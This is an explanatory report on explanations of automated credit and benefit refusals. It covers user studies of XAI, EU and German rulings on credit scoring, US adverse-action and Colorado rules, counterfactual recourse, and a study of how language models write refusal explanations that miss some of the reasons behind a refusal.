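Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. So the better evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to make users more accurate on average. Explanations may still help users of individual systems, because the tasks and explanations studied varied widely.

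Explanations can also affect how confident people are. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined feature attributions based on Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, in 3,735 interactions between people and an AI system. The attributions consistently raised analysts' confidence but did not improve their performance. If staff who must defend a system's output become more confident but no more accurate, they will defend its mistakes more firmly.

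*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) points to a similar risk. In its experiment, participants played a game about running a lemonade stand, with real money at stake. After the AI's advice failed, those who had received fuller explanations were less likely to stop using it. Continuing to use it is helpful if the failure was bad luck but harmful if the model was bad, and participants' willingness to continue does not show which was the case.

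Written explanations may be especially persuasive. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, simple pass-or-reject recommendations brought evaluators closer to the verdicts of four experts, but adding a language model's explanation removed this improvement. Evaluators became more willing to reject proposals, including ones the experts would have advanced. A lender might not notice if its staff wrongly refused applicants in the same way, because it never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

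### Choosing not to know

Explanations could help a loan officer discover that a system discriminates and refuse to go along with it, as well as make more accurate decisions. In the loan-prediction experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants who saw explanations often mentioned trying to ignore gender, which participants without explanations rarely discussed. Yet some followed the biased predictions even after the researchers had told them about the bias. One agreed with a favourable prediction because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay.

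These participants received explanations whether they wanted them or not. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested whether people would choose to see one. Its participants acted as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. They compared two borrowers, one an AI had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk. Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 if the borrower repaid.

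About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the scores. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*.

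To test whether they just wanted to save time, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the experiment's registration, gives this detail as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two groups almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. The participants with money at stake seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable.

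When explanations revealed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%, so most participants who saw these explanations still did not make that change.

A further experiment found that people also pass up explanations by mistake. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason, and then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was too harsh if it was based on the gap, but they offered 25.6% less.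 When Chan walked participants through the logic, their offers rose by 23.7%. The bank managers who knew about their customers' medical bankruptcies were in a similar position, because they could have learned from an explanation whether that knowledge mattered.

Chan's participants were online volunteers playing loan officers for a bonus of a dollar or less. Real loan officers may have more money at stake, but they also have supervisors and legal duties, so the experiment does not show how often bank staff avoid explanations.

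It does show a weakness in any arrangement that relies on users choosing to look at explanations. A bank could put an "explain" button on every screen and truthfully report that its staff have access to explanations, even though the people best placed to notice discrimination have a financial reason not to press it. The bank could display explanations automatically, but most of Chan's informed participants still did not change what they did. It could also stop tying pay to repayment, or give the explanations to someone whose pay does not depend on the loan, such as a regulator who conducts fair-lending examinations.

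A forum could also hold users responsible for choosing not to know. Other participants in Chan's study could reduce the bonuses of people who had accepted biased recommendations, and they imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. A court or regulator could do something similar only if the bank recorded who had opened the explanation, and staff might then open it without reading it. An officer who does read it also needs the power to act on it. Otherwise, she will have to defend a refusal to the customer that she knows is discriminatory.

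## Credit refusals in Europe: the Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA rulings

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. The woman, called CK in court papers, asked how the company had reached this result. Her case led the European Union's highest court to rule on what people can demand after an automated refusal.

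The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The company went to court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to disclose anything more. It had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that nobody could understand the score from this information, and the court's decision became final.

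The company sent CK no new information after losing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, decided that the company had done its duty. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court heard the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court found that the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed very good credit, while the check behind the refusal had found that she could not be trusted to pay 10 euros a month.

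The company had apparently explained a different calculation from the one that led to CK being refused the contract. The explanation was not even behaviourally faithful, because the calculation it described did not produce the same output as the real system. The mismatch was discovered only because the two results were so far apart. If the "equal weighting" explanation had come with a poor score, CK would have had little reason to doubt it.

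The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex; the formula; the value she received for each factor; and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. It is much harder to invent a formula that fits a year of scores than one that fits a single score. But those scores belonged to other people, who also have privacy rights, and the company regarded its method as a trade secret. The Vienna court asked the EU court what CK was entitled to see.

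### The dispute over a right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

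Article 15(1)(h) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and expected consequences. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the law's preamble, but not in either article. Recitals are not binding on their own.

Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) argued that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had put the word "explanation" only in the preamble. They also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase as Article 15, "meaningful information about the logic involved", for what an organisation must tell people around the time it collects their data,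 when it may not yet have decided anything about them. They concluded that the phrase covers how a system works in general, not why it refused a particular person.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, interpreted "meaningful information" by its purpose. They argued that it must mean something to the person who receives it and be enough for that person to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

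The dispute hardly matters when the rule is very simple. A loan applicant who knows that her bank subtracts 10 points for each missed payment can work out her own score from her file. But if the bank uses a model that combines hundreds of inputs, a general description of the model would not tell her why the bank refused her.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) suggested that companies could get around the disagreement by giving people counterfactuals, whether or not the law required it. This would avoid both the difficulty of describing a complex model and the objection that doing so would reveal trade secrets.

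### What the EU court decided

On 27 February 2025 the EU court adopted the broader reading. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

The judges first compared language versions of the law. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Spanish to significant information, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. Like Selbst and Powles, it then considered the purpose of the information, which is mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision. They cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court also used recital 71, the part of the preamble that mentions an explanation, to interpret the binding article.

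A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to someone's data. Dun & Bradstreet had described an "equal weighting", but the court said that if its real profiling was different, the company had to explain how that profiling had reached its result.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. A company cannot excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated to explain. The formula on the expert's list would not by itself have been enough for CK. By the same reasoning, a bank could not satisfy the law by sending a refused applicant a complete mechanistic explanation of its neural network.

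But the Vienna court had asked for details mainly so that someone could check the company's account, and a short explanation is harder to check than a long one. The EU court partly addressed this problem in its answer on trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The EU court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

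A company can no longer end the dispute by declaring its own method secret. An authority with the formula and a year of scores could also run the expert's check without showing CK anyone else's data, but the EU court did not tell authorities to do this. It gave them the information so that they could decide how much CK should see, and left open who would check that a short, readable explanation was true.

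The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. Its usefulness depends on which data the company chooses to vary. If the company had told CK that an older applicant at her address would have received the contract, she could not have changed her age, but she might have had grounds to complain of discrimination. A counterfactual about her income would not have revealed those grounds.

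The EU court pointed to a different part of Article 15 for mistakes in the file itself. That part lets people see the data held about them and check whether it is correct. A refused applicant therefore needs the data to find a mistake and the explanation to judge whether the mistake changed the result, but she may not know to ask for both.

The ruling entitles CK to a description of what Dun & Bradstreet did, but not to a justification. The company does not have to explain why socio-demographic data should count against someone who wants a phone. CK could object to that use of the data only when she contests the decision.

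The ruling came more than five years after CK won her case in 2019, and the dispute then returned to Vienna. In another slow case, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a lower court's decision in June 2026 about an access request first made in April 2021.

### Lawyers judge technical explanations

Companies often plan to use XAI methods to comply with such rules. In *The Explanation Dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts and practitioners to judge XAI explanations in a credit case against the GDPR. They used an online questionnaire, followed by interviews, and found that the explanations were hard to understand and left out information the experts wanted.

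If lawyers struggle with an explanation, most loan applicants probably will too. The study used only one credit example, though, so better-presented explanations might be easier to understand. Even then, the study's other concern would remain, which is that the company and the affected person have different interests. The company usually picks the explanation method and decides what to show, including which applicant is used for comparison in a SHAP breakdown.

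Edwards and Veale (2017) had raised a more basic objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, whose subtitle calls a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a legal right to information about an algorithm can appear to protect people while doing little, because most lack the time and expertise to use it. They saw more promise in measures that examine whole systems, such as impact assessments and certification.

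The 2025 ruling answers part of this objection. Because the EU court tied explanation to the ability to challenge a decision, a judge can ask whether CK could use what she received to challenge hers. A feature attribution that she cannot interpret would fail this test, however sophisticated the method. Companies that send people charts to look compliant are therefore taking a legal risk. But the court could not give people more time or money. CK went through several courts with a lawyer over a contract worth 120 euros a year, and few people would do the same.

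### When a score counts as the decision

In CK's case, one company calculated the score and another refused the contract. The same arrangement is common in Germany, where banks, landlords and phone companies buy scores from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. This arrangement lets each company send a refused customer to the other. The lawyer Hubrig (2026) describes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts") how banks blamed SCHUFA's score, while SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank had made the decision.

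The EU court dealt with this in an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA Holding and Others (Scoring)*, of 7 December 2023. An applicant known as OQ asked SCHUFA about their score after failing to get a loan. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the individual inputs and their weights secret.

The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank would have to give OQ an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), believes the ruling considerably strengthened consumers' rights.

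The SCHUFA ruling also made those rights depend on how the bank uses the score. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, the score may not be decisive, in which case SCHUFA owes no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The customer cannot tell from a refusal whether the officer weighed other evidence or relied on the score alone.

German courts have read the ruling differently. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the appeal court in Nuremberg held that a score is not an automated decision just because it might influence a business. The appeal court in Bamberg went further in OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), requiring the automated decision to take legal effect directly, without anyone else making an independent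 decision. By contrast, the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth (2025)) told a credit bureau to explain which data affected a score and with what weight, and rejected trade secrets as a reason to refuse. It added that people may be able to claim damages for the feeling of powerlessness that opaque scoring causes.

### Four SCHUFA cases at Germany's Federal Court of Justice

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided four cases brought by people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored them. All four had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, uses the written judgments to describe the letters. They listed the data SCHUFA held and each score it had sent to businesses in the previous 12 months, with the estimated probability that the person would pay. They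 also gave a risk rating for each type of data, including past payment defaults, recent credit activity, length of credit history, and general data such as age, gender and number of addresses.

This was already more than CK had received. Someone who had never missed a payment could have noticed a bad rating for payment defaults and looked for the error in the list of stored data. But *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants also wanted to know about the method behind the scores. A letter might rate an applicant's payment record as good but her short credit history as risky. Without the weights, she cannot tell whether the short history led to the refusal or hardly mattered.

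SCHUFA had long been able to keep such details secret. In lecture slides on credit scoring, Blasek (2025) traces this to a 2014 judgment in which the same Federal Court of Justice protected the score formula as a trade secret. According to her slides, people learned roughly what kind of method SCHUFA used, for example "logistic regression", but not which items counted or by how much. Logistic regression is a standard way of turning weighted inputs into a probability, so a refused applicant learns almost nothing from the name about why they were refused.

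The 2026 judgments require more when a score was decisive for a contract. SCHUFA must then explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The court also held that the 2023 letters were not enough in such a case.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, because the right to an explanation exists only if a business relied decisively on the score. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden appeal court's orders that SCHUFA provide more information. The Dresden court must now check, for each score, whether the conditions for the right are met. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it must also decide how detailed the explanation has to be. The claimants have to reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

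At the same time, the court made it much easier to prove that a score was decisive. Claimants need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business made an unfavourable decision about a contract soon afterwards. A court will then presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule", because when thunder soon follows lightning, people assume that the lightning caused it. According to Rijo, the judgments name six appeal courts that had demanded too much of consumers. Hesse (2026) points out in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that an outsider could hardly ever prove how heavily a business had relied on a score.

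The presumption closes much of the gap left by the 2023 ruling. A company that denies the score influenced its decision now has to produce the evidence, so a refused customer no longer has to find out what the loan officer was thinking.

SCHUFA calculates a "base score" only for consumers, who see it when they request their data. The Federal Court of Justice doubted whether the right under Article 15(1)(h) covers this score, presumably because businesses never receive it and so cannot base a refusal on it. That makes legal sense, but the base score is the one many people know. The example in Blasek's slides shows a base score of 99.62% and separate scores of 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for online and mail-order shops. Anyone who asks about the base score may get an answer about a number that played no part in the refusal, much as CK did.

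Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest of the outcome. People can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have been refused a loan or a flat, and she argues that citizens should be able to question such systems before that happens. Articles 13 and 14 partly support her, since they require companies to provide information about automated decisions without waiting for a refusal. The German court can respond that, in the EU court's view, the explanation exists mainly to help someone contest a decision, and that there is nothing to contest before a refusal.

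Some checks are possible earlier. People can ask for their stored data at any time and have mistakes corrected, and data protection authorities can demand any information they need from a credit bureau. An authority is also better placed than a single consumer to detect a flaw in the weights themselves, because it can compare many people's scores. Whether this power protects anyone depends on how often authorities use it.

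More than three years after their letters, the four claimants still don't have the explanation they asked for. SCHUFA has introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, so if they win in Dresden, they will learn how an outgoing model weighed data about them in 2023. People who have been refused since then will benefit more, because they can rely on the presumption and the duty to explain weights.

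### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Two newer EU laws add rights to explanation that do not depend on a decision being fully automated.

Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

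The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, but the Commission also proposed postponing the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. That delay would let lenders argue that the Article 86 right covers no systems until the classification rule takes effect.

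The new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, is more specific. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes an explanation of the assessment and a review of both the assessment and the decision.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
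|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The organisation using the AI system | The lender |
| Human involvement | The decision must be solely automated, though a decisive score counts | A human may make the final decision | A human may make the final decision |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
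| Right to a review | Human intervention and a right to contest, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | None in the article itself | Review of the assessment and the decision |

The directive makes the company that can reverse a refusal responsible for both explaining and reviewing it. That could help the bank customers described earlier, who took their questions to an employee with no power over the system. But a lender that buys scores will need information from the credit bureau to explain them, and if the bureau supplies only a number, the employee will know no more than before.

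The same reform added a new rule on scoring, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which Hubrig reports took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, had supported the aim of creating legal certainty after the 2023 SCHUFA ruling but argued that the draft failed to do so. It objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data. Such a ban goes further than any right to explanation, because people do not have to discover from an explanation that their street counted against them and then persuade someone that it should not have.

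Neither of the newer EU laws would clearly have helped CK, so she would still have to rely on the GDPR. A contract that charges a monthly fee for an ongoing phone service does not count as credit under the directive. The AI Act does not cover systems that only apply rules written by people, so Article 86 would not apply to the credit check if Dun & Bradstreet had used a fixed formula made up of such rules.

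## Refusals with reasons attached: US credit notices and benefit denials

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to notify the applicant, usually within 30 days. This "adverse action notice" must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a rejected applicant, unlike the SCHUFA claimants, does not have to show that a score was decisive.

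Regulation B requires a lender that refuses an applicant to name the factors it actually used. It cannot just write that she missed its minimum score or did not meet its internal standards. But it does not have to say how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If the age of her car lowered her score, the lender has to name it, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain the connection, so she learns a cause of the refusal without getting a justification for it.

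A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit report. The lender must then name the credit bureau, disclose the score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. This may be the most useful part of the letter for someone whose file includes missed payments by another person with the same name. If the letter gives "missed payments" as a reason, she can check the payments listed in the report and find the ones that aren't hers.

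### From a score to a reason code

Lenders usually take their reasons from a standard list of short phrases, called reason codes, each linked to a factor in the score. A lender can choose among them by comparing the applicant with other people on each factor and reporting the factors on which she scored furthest below them. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several comparisons, including with all applicants and with those who only just passed.

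Comparing an applicant with different groups can produce different reasons. The loan applicant with an income of 36,000 euros and two missed payments loses 4 points on income and 15 on missed payments when the bank compares her with its average applicant, so missed payments would be listed first. People who only just pass might earn 50,000 euros and have 1.8 missed payments on average, for a score of 32. Compared with them, she loses 14 points on income and only 2 on missed payments, so income would be listed first.

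If a score uses only two factors, the bank can list both. A real score may use dozens, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The comparison then determines which reasons the bank leaves out, and if the applicant's file contains a mistake, those may include the one she needed to see.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. Under the first, a lender cannot use an algorithm if its complexity prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Under the second, a lender using the checklist of common reasons on Regulation B's sample form cannot tick the closest item if that was not the real reason.

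On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three grounds in its Federal Register notice (2025): it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. The bureau claimed that much of its guidance had gone beyond the law, but it did not single out either circular. It also left open the possibility of reissuing some documents.

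The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. But the bureau became less likely to check, because it announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require and would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Bank regulators and other bodies can still act, and refused applicants can sue under the Act themselves. In an article for consumer lawyers, the National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), explains how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A judge does not have to follow them but may find their reading of the law persuasive.

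### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado is extending a duty to explain decisions well beyond credit. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

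The law covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits, but exempts many insurers and healthcare organisations from its main duties. It applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a human makes the final decision. California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only when a business decides without meaningful human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

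Within 30 days of a refusal, the organisation must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also explain how to find out which kinds of personal data the system used and where they came from. The person can then ask how to correct factual errors, though not scores or predictions, and can request a human review. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, know the principal factors behind the output and have the authority to override the decision. The bank employees who could only apologise to refused customers had neither that knowledge nor that authority. However, the organisation only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

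The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August 2026, add a requirement to give reasons, which the law itself does not explicitly contain. Under the draft, "internal standards or policies" is too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. So is "health condition information", even though it does not tell the applicant which condition the organisation had on file. If a score was a principal reason, the organisation must disclose the score and identify the data behind it. It must also disclose any inferences it made, such as an applicant's socioeconomic status inferred from her job history and location.

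The department revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the revised draft still went beyond the law. He asked that companies' obligations start at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

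Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new rights. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the US privacy organisation EPIC, criticises the lack of a right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give most violators 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for the department's extra work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. A refused job applicant in Colorado will get a more detailed letter than before, but the attorney general will have little capacity to review inadequate letters. Refused borrowers are better off because they keep their federal right to sue. Their lenders can send a single notice for both laws if it meets both sets of requirements.

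### The nearest application the bank would approve

Reason codes show an applicant what counted against her, and a counterfactual is meant to show her what would have led to approval. Write *x* for her recorded values, *f* for the model, and *d* for a measure of distance between two sets of values. A counterfactual explanation is then the *x′* that solves this problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) = approve

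In words, it is the nearest application that the model would approve. To calculate a distance, the bank has to put thousands of euros and missed payments on the same scale. One way is to divide the change in each factor by the amount it typically varies between applicants, then add the results. The table shows how far the loan applicant is from three applications the model would approve if incomes typically vary by 20,000 euros and if they vary by 5,000, with missed payments typically varying by one in both cases.

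| Change | Distance if incomes vary by 20,000 | Distance if incomes vary by 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 50,000 euros | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Have no missed payments | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Earn 40,000 euros and have one missed payment | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The applicant and the rule are the same in both cases, but the bank would tell her to earn 50,000 euros in the first, and to earn 40,000 euros and have one fewer missed payment in the second.

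She may also be unable to make the smallest change that would get her approved. She cannot undo a payment she missed last year, and can only wait for it to drop off her file. Researchers who study recourse therefore consider only changes an applicant can make, and look for the ones that would take the least effort. Advice is actionable only if she can follow it and the bank would then approve her original request, not just half the loan. Side effects matter too, because a new job might raise her income but shorten her length of employment, which the score may also use. For some applicants no available change would work, and they should honestly be told that.

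### A true reason and a second refusal

An applicant who does everything a refusal letter implies may still be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact alone bars the family from public housing. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, received the rules and the application. It correctly explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

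V calls the missing property "recourse validity". An explanation is recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval, without altering the request itself. Formally, let *D* be the decision rule, *x* the application and *C* the set of cited facts, excluding any that define the request. The explanation is recourse-valid if some application *y* is identical to *x* outside *C* and *D*(*y*) = allow.

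V also uses "reason" in a precise sense, to mean a smallest set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. The family's refusal has two reasons, the assets and the home, and it stands as long as either remains. To overturn it, the family has to change at least one fact in every reason. A letter that names only one reason gives them enough to do this only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. The assets and the home are separate facts, so the letter has to name both.

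The loan applicant's two missed payments and her income, by contrast, guarantee a refusal only in combination, so they count as a single reason in V's sense. A higher income could make up for the missed payments, and with a clean record she would pass on her current income. A letter that mentions either one therefore gives her something she could change to get the loan. Benefit rules more often contain conditions that are each enough to exclude a person.

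V converted seven sets of rules into programs that give an exact answer for every possible application. Four came from software that controls access to documents, code and computing resources, and three from US food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. In six of the seven, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. The exception was the rules for a code-sharing site, where every reason involved the same missing role, so giving the person that role removed them all. V counted each possible combination of facts once, however rare it is in practice, so the percentages describe the rules and do not show how many real applicants are affected.

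### Twenty language models explain refusals

V then gave 20 language models the rules and refusals from these systems, and asked them to explain each decision in two to four sentences for an audit log. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and V's programs calculated whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. V also labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic method on 95% of them.

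On refusals for which the rules supplied more than one reason, the five commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time. Fifteen open models, which anyone can download, ranged from 23% to 97%. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, asked to name every rule | 4 open models with reasoning switched on | 5 commercial models |
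|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

An agency that checked whether these explanations were true would not notice the problem. V measured how well such a check separates explanations that give recourse from those that don't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For the small open models, checking whether an explanation named a true reason scored 0.93 on refusals with a single reason, but 0.49 on refusals with several. Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason were still inadequate, because a person who acted on them would have been refused again.

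Language models used as judges made the same mistake when V asked them about correctness. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings were only slightly better than guessing at picking out those that gave recourse. V also asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 on this question and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An agency could screen its letters by asking a model this second question, but it would first have to test the model on cases with known answers.

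Several changes improved the explanations. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised scores by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had much room to improve. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their scores from 40–77% to 89–99%. Two models given both changes scored 97% to 98%, and 84% to 90% on refusals with four or more reasons. When V supplied every reason, calculated from the rules, three small models averaged 95%. This last approach is probably best for an agency that already uses a program to make its decisions, since the program can list the reasons and the language model only has to write them up.

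Asking the models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. It also exposed a weakness in the measure, which counts an explanation as recourse-valid if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation recommends a different change. V therefore had the programs apply the changes that three small models suggested. More than 80% of their explanations proposed a usable change, but only 17% to 21% led to approval. In another test, 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, and their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of cases. The rates in the table are therefore upper limits on how often a person who followed the advice would succeed.

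### What reason codes can and cannot do

Short explanations look better in studies with people. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), whose user studies V summarises, found that reason codes helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did. Each refusal in those studies had a single reason, so the result is compatible with V's. If there is only one obstacle, naming it may be all the help a person needs, and a lender gains little by also calculating the smallest change that would have led to approval.

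V asked six language models to play the reader of a refusal with several reasons and choose which facts to change. When given only one reason, they chose facts that would reverse the decision in at most 4% of attempts. When given all the reasons, they succeeded in 11% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model. V did not test people on such refusals, and real applicants might suspect a second obstacle more often than these models did, or phone the office and ask.

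Reason codes can also fail when a decision rests on a score. Cheon and colleagues (2025), another study V cites, found that the codes often list features that cannot alter the decision, however much they change. For example, an applicant at the same bank who earns 25,000 euros and has three missed payments scores −5. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 15 points on income and 25 on missed payments, so the bank lists missed payments first. But with a clean record she would still score only 25, and the cutoff is 30. The code correctly identifies what lost her the most points, but not what would get her the loan. She could wait years for the missed payments to leave her file and still be refused.

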